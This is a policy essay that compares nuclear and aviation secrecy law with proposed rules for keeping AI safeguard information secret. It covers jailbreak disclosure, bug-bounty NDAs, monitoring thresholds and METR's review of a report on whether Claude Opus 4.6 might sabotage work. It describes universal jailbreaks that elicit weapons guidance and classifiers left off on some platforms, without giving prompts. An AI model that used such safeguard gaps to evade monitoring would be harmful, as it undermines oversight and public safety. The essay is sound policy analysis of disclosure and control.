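The NRC can argue that Section 147 binds people who find a weakness themselves, because the section sets no condition on how a person learned a plant's security measures and its civil penalties are not limited to licensees. But the section lets the NRC prohibit only "unauthorized disclosure", a phrase that fits someone trusted with a document better than someone who never saw one. The preceding section of the U.S. Code also denies the NRC any power to restrict information beyond what a law grants. The NRC could plausibly threaten an observer on the road, but it might well lose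 in court.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once used its secrecy rules to threaten an outside critic. On 11 September 2003 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wrote to the NRC's chairman to argue that mock attacks at the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, had been too easy. According to POGO (2005), the NRC asked it to stop distributing the letter, threatened civil and criminal sanctions, and refused to say which passages were protected. POGO could therefore "remain silent or risk criminal prosecution". After POGO hired lawyers and threatened to sue, the NRC identified the passages. It dropped some of its claims after senior officials became involved.

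This is POGO's account. The group had not discovered everything independently, because it had interviewed people with inside knowledge. But by the NRC's later description, the regulation in force in 2003 did not clearly cover a group like POGO. The current wording would give the NRC a stronger case.

The revised letter is still damaging. POGO wrote in it that all three mock attacks took place in daylight, between 4 and 6 pm, that the attackers used a single entry point, and that the guards knew to within an hour when to expect them. So a critic can make a strong case without the protected details, provided somebody tells the critic which details are protected.

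Other critics asked for a formal way to challenge SGI designations. The Society of Environmental Journalists complained that the system lacked the checks that apply to classified information, according to the Reporters Committee's *Environmental journalists protest information safeguarding rule* (2005). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) replied that it did not want to silence anyone, that case-by-case appeals would be cumbersome, and that the public could comment on the categories of protected information. Commenting on categories is little help to somebody whose own letter the agency has declared illegal to publish, and who would have to go to court to challenge that decision.

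Outside criticism can also improve security. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that citizens had used security information from the NRC in the early 1990s to win stronger protection for nuclear plants.

If Congress applied the same three verbs to AI safeguards, the rule would reach far more people than the nuclear one does, because anyone with an account might produce a jailbreak, while very few people will ever work out a guard plan.

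### Nuclear weapons: secret from birth

US nuclear secrecy law applies even to people who make a discovery on their own. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton analysis of how the Act might apply to AI, explain that Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a student working alone from public sources. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

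The Act does not make every disclosure a crime. The penalties Zhang and Henderson describe apply to someone who intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government applied a secrecy rule to a writer who had worked out the main ideas behind the hydrogen bomb himself. Howard Morland, who had no security clearance, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees for an article in *The Progressive*, a magazine. The government argued that although the underlying science was public, Morland had put certain concepts together for the first time. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication until a trial could take place. He thought the article, though not a do-it-yourself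 guide, might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and that this harm could not be undone.

The order lasted about six months. Other people began working out the same ideas, and on 16 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government abandoned the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in its November issue. The case never went to trial, and the appeals court dismissed the magazine's appeal without deciding whether the injunction had been lawful.

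The case is therefore a weak precedent, because one district judge's preliminary ruling binds no other court. It is more informative as a practical test of the doctrine, and the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to copy the doctrine. The government won the ruling but still could not keep the secret, because Morland was not the only person able to work it out.

### Bomb designs and the prompts that extract them

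Zhang and Henderson think the Act may well apply to AI. If a model gave someone instructions for a nuclear bomb, its developer might be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had assembled the instructions from public sources. They see a "high chance" that a developer would be liable. They suggest that the weights of an open-weight model could themselves be born secret if anyone could extract the information from them. If the developer can filter what a model says, perhaps only the answers would be born secret.

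A "high chance" seems too strong, since it rests mainly on one injunction that the government gave up defending, and Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that the ruling is not binding. But they make a good point about intent. Judge Warren more or less assumed that the magazine had reason to expect harm once the government had shown the article was dangerous. AI companies have published warnings that their models may soon help people build weapons, and a prosecutor could quote those warnings against them. A company that had never looked for the danger might be in a better legal position.

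Even on Zhang and Henderson's reading, the Act would not cover most AI safeguard information. A bomb design that a jailbroken model produced could be Restricted Data, but the prompt that extracted it contains no information about bombs. The Act does not cover biology at all, so a way past a biology classifier is even further outside it. Zhang and Henderson end by doubting whether restricting information is the right tool, because Morland and an undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 both worked from public sources.

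### When is it right to restrict a discovery?

A prior restraint is a court order that forbids publication in advance, and American courts accept it less readily than any other form of censorship. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren said the hydrogen bomb article was different because the Pentagon Papers were historical, the government had given no convincing reason why they endangered national security, and no statute had authorised an injunction against them.

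Congress could pass a secrecy statute for AI safeguards, but the government would find it much harder to show that a typical jailbreak is as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb. Punishing people after they publish avoids the rule against prior restraint, but the Supreme Court has protected people who publish truthful information they obtained lawfully, unless the state has an exceptionally strong reason to punish them.

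The case for restricting some discoveries is still serious. Instructions for making a pandemic virus are equally dangerous whether an honest scientist works them out or a spy steals them, and nobody can recall them once they are online. In December 2011 a US advisory board that could only make requests asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board accepted revised versions a few months later, and both papers appeared. The Dutch government went further and required the Rotterdam scientists who wrote one of the papers to obtain an export licence before sending it abroad.

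A jailbreak is one step removed from information like this because it is a way to get dangerous answers, and the developer can block it. The argument for secrecy is strongest for the answers themselves, fairly strong for the exact prompts of a universal jailbreak that still works on biological weapons questions, and weak for a prompt the developer has already blocked. There is almost no security argument for forbidding people to say that a company's safeguards failed. A broad rule might cover all four, including news of the failure, which a company or regulator would most like to keep quiet.

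### Silence by contract

For now, most secrecy obligations on people who find weaknesses themselves come from private agreements with companies. The First Amendment limits what governments can forbid, but a company can ask people to promise silence in exchange for money or access.

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of use. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, point out that probing a model for harmful answers breaks those terms. Companies that invite reports of ordinary software flaws often promise not to punish people who look for them in good faith. But many exclude jailbreaks from these programmes, so the promise may not apply. The most likely penalty is a ban, after which the user loses the account but still knows the jailbreak. A ban probably deters researchers who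 work under their own names more than criminals, who can open another account under a false name.

Bug bounties impose stricter terms. Anthropic's programme for biological and similar weapons forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is unclear whether either company's terms allow a tester to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

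Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this system broken. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Companies that do accept reports grade the severity themselves, usually by unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that some companies may prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a written record could help people who sue them later.

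Both men have a stake in this because they find jailbreaks professionally. But they concede the developers' main reason for confidentiality, that criminals could use a published jailbreak until the company repairs it. Developers could add that a repaired jailbreak may still point to a wider weakness that they have not fixed. Paying for silence also gives a finder an alternative to selling on the black market.

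These reasons justify keeping exact prompts secret, at least for a time, but they don't justify requiring a tester to get permission before telling a government or another company with the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let testers tell either without permission, and describe their work in general terms after the flaw is repaired or a fixed waiting period ends.

Anthropic already does something similar for cybersecurity. After the June suspension, it opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 that pays nothing and requires no non-disclosure agreement. People who use it may report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The essay attributes the difference between the two programmes to government pressure. That is plausible, but another possible reason is that defenders can patch software against a cyberattack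 and have no comparably quick remedy for a new pathogen.

Strict confidentiality terms can reduce secrecy by discouraging people from reporting weaknesses privately. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report in June, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Many jailbreakers refuse to sign and post their findings on X.

### A jailbreak found in Brazil

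Suppose a researcher in Brazil finds a universal jailbreak for biology questions on an American company's model. Two weeks earlier, a bounty tester had reported the same jailbreak, and the company had recorded it as confidential. The Brazilian researcher does not know about the earlier report and plans to present the prompts at a conference. The table shows what would happen to her under each kind of rule, assuming the United States had extended the first three to AI safeguards.

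| Kind of rule | Would it bind her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Like SSI | Probably not | She is on no list of covered persons, unless she sends the government a formal assessment |
| Like SGI | Perhaps | She has arguably "produced" protected information, but she could hardly have broken the rule wilfully |
| Like Restricted Data | Yes | Only the subject matters, though a criminal penalty would still depend on her intent or on what she had reason to believe |
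| Terms of use | Yes, for the probing | She accepted them when she opened the account |
| Bounty agreement | Only if she signs it | She has promised nothing so far |

None of these rules binds her just because the company has recorded the jailbreak as confidential. Ordinary American trade-secret law would not help the company much either, because it expressly allows people to discover a secret independently.

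On paper, a born-secret rule could cover her even in Brazil. The U.S. Code provides for removing some information about other countries' atomic programmes from Restricted Data, which implies that Restricted Data can include information that did not originate in the United States. But the rule would be hard to enforce against her if she is Brazilian by birth, because Brazil's constitution would forbid her extradition. In practice, an American rule would bind American researchers and leave her free to speak, unless she wanted to visit or work in the United States.

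If the company asked the person who found the jailbreak to keep quiet, it would have to admit that the jailbreak is real and still works. The NRC faced a similar choice when POGO asked it which passages to remove. The company's admission would do little harm, because she has already seen the jailbreak work.

Her report is also useful, even though the company already knew about the weakness. If outsiders find this jailbreak six times a year on average, there is about a 21% chance that one will find it within two weeks of the first report. If they find it only once in two years, the chance is about 2%. Her discovery is therefore roughly eleven times as likely if the jailbreak is easy to find, so a company that dismissed her report as a duplicate would miss a good reason to fix the weakness quickly.

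The company's best option is probably to give her a date for the repair and ask her to wait. Even if outsiders discover the jailbreak six times a year, another one probably won't find it during a ten-day repair, so her silence would protect people. If the company has done nothing after six months, there is a 95% chance at that rate that somebody else has found it too, and her silence then mostly protects the company.

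## Which parts of the nuclear and aviation rules could work for AI?

A government could apply some parts of the nuclear and aviation secrecy rules to AI safeguards without adopting the rest. For example, an American rule might stop an employee from selling a list of unpatched jailbreaks even if it could not bind a researcher in Brazil.

People who compare AI with nuclear technology often want to copy a whole institution. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because a nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI is a warning. Some of the works warn about secrecy. Ord pointed to the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and argued that an AI project with equally tight security would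 still leak its key ideas to rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs.

Both warnings are about the secret of how to build a powerful technology, which rivals want far more than a monitoring threshold. But the point about deliberation applies just as well to a company deciding whether its classifiers are good enough.

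AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a group of countries cannot control AI by controlling the supply of an ingredient, because AI has none as scarce as plutonium or enriched uranium. That is a good argument against adopting the controls on nuclear material, but not against adopting the rules for Safeguards Information (SGI), because a guard plan is as easy to copy as a jailbreak. The article instead recommends models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which requires countries to protect each other's aviation security information.

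The table gives a judgement on each part of the two regimes.

| Part | How SGI and SSI handle it | For AI safeguards | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined categories | A list in the regulations | Carries over | A list limits what a company can call a security secret |
| Outside designator | The holder marks; the NRC or TSA can overrule | Needs changing | Safeguards change too fast for approval in advance |
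| Need to know | Required by both | Carries over | Developers already work this way |
| Background checks | Required for most SGI, optional for SSI | Needs changing | Checks take longer than repairs and reveal little about foreign staff |
| Handling rules | Locks, page markings, isolated computers for most SGI | Mostly fails | Classifiers have to run on connected servers |
| Penalties for disclosure | Civil for SSI, also criminal for SGI | Needs changing | They suit insiders but not people who find a weakness themselves |
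| Review | No regular schedule | Needs strengthening | Old marks would pile up within months |
| Expiry | Automatic only for a few items, such as shipment schedules | Needs changing | A model version is a better clock than a calendar |

### The hard cases

A list of protected AI information could include monitoring thresholds, the signals that lead to action against an account, the criteria for exemptions, classifier training data and unrepaired jailbreaks. It would also need a cut-off to exclude minor jailbreaks, such as one that only makes a model swear. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale could supply that cut-off. The scale compares each jailbreak with existing tools, and Tom's Hardware notes that this baseline moves as models improve. A category based on the scale would therefore drop old jailbreaks as the abilities they unlock became common. Biology would need a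 separate scale, and its examples could hardly be made public.

TSA makes the final decision on what counts as SSI, and Congress could give a federal office the same power over information about AI safeguards, but speed would be a problem. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill from November 2026 that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before its release, and possibly 30 more. An office that took as long over each secrecy mark would often rule on safeguards that no longer existed. It would have to let developers mark information first and correct the marks later, as TSA does with airports.

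The need-to-know rule is easier to carry over. Anthropic keeps a list of the specific chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It shares the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

Background checks would be harder to adapt to AI. A nuclear plant can wait for an FBI check because the guard plan will still be in force when the result arrives. An AI company that discovers a universal jailbreak needs its classifier engineers, and perhaps a biologist, within hours, so it would have to vet people in advance and keep some of them on call.

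Outsiders sometimes need access too, and the aviation rules are a better model for this than the nuclear ones. In 2006 Congress let parties to federal civil lawsuits see sensitive security information (SSI) if they had a substantial need for it, after a background check and under a judge's protective order. Victims of an attack that a jailbroken model made possible might similarly need the developer's test results for a lawsuit.

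Most of the handling rules would not work for AI. A guard plan can be kept in a cabinet, but a classifier has to run on the servers that handle customer requests, so its developer cannot keep it on a computer with no network connection. Encryption and a log of who opened each file would help more. Fingerprint checks also don't help when the reader is a model, as when Claude Mythos 5 checked Anthropic's draft risk report, so a rule for AI would have to state which models may open which files.

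Criminal penalties would probably add less than their supporters expect, because an employee who sells a list of unrepaired jailbreaks is probably already stealing trade secrets, a federal crime since 1996. A new offence would matter mainly for information with no commercial value and for unpaid leaks. The more important gap is that neither the nuclear nor the aviation rules fine a holder for marking too much information as protected.

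### What too much secrecy has cost

Over-marking was a problem in the aviation regime from its early years under TSA. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration* (2005) found that the agency lacked adequate controls on marking and adequate training for the staff who did it, and called for clear policies and oversight. In 2006 Congress ordered TSA to release SSI on request once it was three years old, unless it was part of a current plan or directive, it contained current security information, or the Secretary of Homeland Security gave a written reason to withhold it. GAO reported in 2007 that TSA had acted on its recommendations. In 2009 Congress barred the use of the SSI label to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

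Better guidance did not remove the motive to misuse the SSI label. In 2014, House oversight committee staff from both parties concluded that TSA had marked some information as SSI to keep it from the public, and had released other information against the advice of its own SSI office. An AI rule should copy the 2009 ban, especially the part about competition, but add a penalty, because a ban without one is easy to ignore.

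The case of Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, shows that information can be labeled after it has been disclosed. In July 2003, days after a briefing about a possible hijacking plot, TSA sent marshals in Las Vegas a text message cancelling all their overnight missions until early August. MacLean's supervisor told him the goal was to save money on hotels. He complained within the government without success, then told a television network's reporter. Members of Congress protested, and TSA reversed the decision within a day.

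TSA fired MacLean in 2006 for disclosing a message it considered SSI, although it had sent the message to ordinary phones without an SSI marking. It formally declared the message SSI only after firing him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him 7–2. Federal law protects whistleblowers unless a law specifically prohibits their disclosure, and the Court held that TSA's regulation was not a "law" in that sense.

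TSA had a reason for secrecy, since a hijacker could have used information about which flights had no marshals. But the disclosure let the public learn about a dangerous decision in time to change it. An AI company's engineer who revealed that a classifier was off on some platform would be in much the same position, but the ruling would not protect them, because it interprets a statute for federal employees. If Congress banned the disclosure of AI safeguard information by statute, it would also need to write an exception for whistleblowers.

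Secrecy has also slowed repairs. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study whether terrorists could attack the pools where nuclear plants keep spent fuel. The Academies delivered a classified report in July 2004. The public version did not appear until April 2005, after a dispute with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) over what it could contain. In March 2005, the NRC sent Congress an unclassified letter disputing some of the advice, when the public could read the letter but not the study.

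The study found that an attack that drained a pool might start a fire and release a large amount of radioactive material. It recommended simple measures, such as placing hotter fuel next to cooler fuel and installing water sprays. It also found that security restrictions were hindering this work by discouraging the NRC from sharing its analyses with plant operators. SGI exists to protect information like the worst places to hit a pool, but the operators lacked analyses they needed to fix the weaknesses. An AI rule that stopped one developer from warning another about a shared weakness would repeat this mistake.

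### Would companies judge their own secrets better?

Companies have more reasons than TSA to hide a failure, including lawsuits, competitors and the share price. They also have some reasons to be open that an agency doesn't, since customers can leave and a rival may be more candid. The best evidence comes from one company that let an outsider check its work.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. METR read the unredacted text and mostly approved of the five redactions, which it judged on their scope, the reason Anthropic gave, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redacted text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. Four redactions were labeled "intellectual property protection". One of these contained no intellectual property, but METR accepted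 that the text was commercially sensitive. METR thought that part of one passage could have been public with little harm, and that the only redaction made for public safety was also for operational security. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

Access mattered more for the claim that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's record to be reassuring. Public readers had to take this claim on trust, but Anthropic told METR privately how the scale and training had changed. Partly on that basis, METR judged the changes too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about its successor. It could publish that judgement without the details. Private information also helped Anthropic. After seeing more results from a scan of the model's training tasks, METR reduced another concern from significant to minor. Despite its doubts about the comparison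 with Opus 4.5, METR agreed that the overall risk was very low.

METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. The company had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the report's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence.

These reviews suggest that Anthropic's redactions were mostly reasonable, but a company that expected to do badly would not have invited METR. METR also did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out each fact it shared only in private. This kind of review could miss the incident that Anthropic later cut from its August report if nobody showed it to the reviewer.

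Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, and dozens of other organisations wrote to the Senate in September that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and called for mandatory audits by independent bodies. On the evidence so far, companies that decide which of their own information is secret probably do it about as well as TSA when an outsider can read the full text, and worse when no outsider can.

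### Examiners inside the company

Several arrangements already provide for outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, can demand an outside review. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 includes internal and external auditors to assess safety. But the accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

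On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An evaluator with that access could see monitoring thresholds and unfixed jailbreaks, and notice what a report leaves out.

Anthropic has also been lobbying for a bill described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. An outside evaluator registered with the Department of Commerce would examine each developer periodically and report an imminent catastrophe to the department within 72 hours. The department would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the model. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the evaluator stayed independent, which is hard to guarantee. For secrecy rules, the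 judge is the part worth copying, because in its dispute with the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the NRC both decided what was secret and made the threats.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, is the proposal closest to the nuclear model. Under it, federal agencies and the Department of Energy's laboratories would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the department sorts nuclear facilities by hazard. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies with the most advanced models, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and review the safeguards while the companies were still building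 the models. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties.

The framework has no rule about who may read what the examiners learn, and it would need one. It also uses bank examiners as a model, and they work under strict confidentiality. Their findings belong to the regulator, and a bank generally may not publish them. Under the same rule, an AI developer might be unable to publish an examiner's criticism of its classifiers. The public might then learn less than it does from METR's voluntary reviews, although the government would know much more.

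Finding enough examiners would also take time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that one proposed federal framework relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take several years to develop. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who sponsored the bill on National Security Agency reviews, said outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He was arguing for his own bill, but a reviewer of secrecy marks would face the same shortage.

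### A narrower rule

The parts that survive could form a much smaller rule than SGI or SSI. It might have these terms:

- It protects unpublished details of safeguards against mass-casualty weapons and serious cyberattacks, if disclosure would significantly increase the danger and outsiders are unlikely to learn the detail first by probing. The existence of a safeguard is never secret, and a failure stops being secret once the developer has repaired it.
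- Each mark names the model, the classifier version and the settings it describes. It lapses when the developer retires them, and after a year in any case, unless the developer gives a written reason to renew it.
- A reviewer outside the company can read anything marked and remove the mark. The developer can appeal to a judge.
- The rule binds the developer, its staff and contractors, and anyone who receives the information under an agreement. It exempts people who discover the same thing themselves, and employees who report a danger to Congress or a regulator.
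- A holder may warn another developer that has the same weakness.

The probing test needs a numerical threshold to be enforceable. In the earlier model, the probability that outsiders find a detail before the developer replaces it is *r*/(*r* + *u*), where *r* is the rate of rediscovery and *u* is the rate of replacement. The rule could set the threshold at one half, which would protect a detail only while the developer replaces it faster than outsiders find it.

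Under the earlier guesses, a monitoring threshold that users cannot observe passes the test easily. A jailbreak that outsiders rediscover six times a year passes if the developer usually repairs such jailbreaks in less than two months. If repairs take four months, outsiders have a 67% chance of rediscovering the jailbreak before it is fixed, so it would lose its protection and the developer could no longer require others to keep it secret.

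Nobody can observe *r* directly, but developers could estimate it from duplicate reports. Suppose bounty testers report 40 jailbreaks in a year, repairs take a month on average, and other testers report ten of the jailbreaks again before they are repaired. The chance of rediscovery before repair is then about a quarter. With *u* at 12, *r* is about four a year. The true figure is probably higher because some people who find a jailbreak never report it.

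The expiry could work as follows for the threshold of 70 that several governments wanted to see. The developer marks the number when it introduces the monitoring system, then lowers the threshold to 65 six months later. The mark on the old number would lapse, but the developer asks to renew it because knowing the old threshold would help an attacker guess the new one. The reviewer agrees to renew it for a year. When the developer replaces the whole scoring system, neither number helps an attacker, and both become public. Researchers can then check whether the company's monitoring was as strict as it claimed at the time.

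The reviewer could check a random sample of a developer's marks instead of reading everything. If a tenth of the marks were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one wrong mark 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). The rule could require a full review whenever the sample included a wrong mark.

The contractors' platforms where Anthropic's classifiers were off are a useful test of the rule. While the gap was open, anyone with an account there who learned of it could have exploited it, so the rule would have kept its existence secret. The protection would have ended once the gap was fixed, and Anthropic could have warned other developers directly.

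### Objections to the narrower rule

Opponents could say that nobody needs a new regime. Contracts already bind staff and testers, trade-secret law covers theft, and the state laws let developers redact. A developer may not need one even to protect a weakness it shares with the government from release under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Since 2002, federal law has exempted from FOIA the security information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about critical infrastructure, and Congress could extend that exemption to AI. This objection is serious, but the exemption would not provide the outside reviewer, the expiry date or the protection for independent finders, all of which limit secrecy. Given the choice, companies would probably prefer the exemption to a regime with those limits.

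The probing test could also give developers that value secrecy a reason to build more safeguards that users cannot observe, because it protects those safeguards most. The dispute over Claude Fable 5's hidden limits showed how such safeguards can harm honest users. Requiring developers to disclose that a safeguard exists would not fully solve this problem, because Anthropic had disclosed that those limits existed.

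A harder problem is that the test withdraws protection from the weaknesses that last longest. If a jailbreak exploits something basic about how language models work, the developer may need a year to fix it, and the jailbreak would be ineligible for protection if outsiders found it twice a year. Yet it may be the one that most deserves protection, since publishing it would let any novice use it until it was fixed. Airport detectors have the same problem. If the earlier guesses are right, outsiders find a weakness in a detector twice as fast as TSA replaces the machine, but TSA would still be right not to publish it. The reviewer would need the power to extend protection when the possible harm is extreme, as with biological weapons, but developers would soon ask for an extension in every case.

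A detail that passes the test when the developer marks it may fail three months later because attack software has improved, and nobody would notice until the next review. Reviewing every few months would help, but it would require more specialists, who are already scarce.

Adding a reader creates another possible source of leaks, but the effect is small. If the reviewer's office leaked a given secret once in 20 years on average, the useful life of the monitoring threshold would fall by about ten days, from just over nine months. The larger risk is that someone steals everything at once, because a single reviewer for the whole industry would hold information about the unrepaired weaknesses of every major developer. The reviewer could avoid creating that collection by reading the files on each company's premises, as Illinois allows developers to require of their auditors. But each company would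 then control which files the reviewer sees, unless the reviewer had the same access as an employee.
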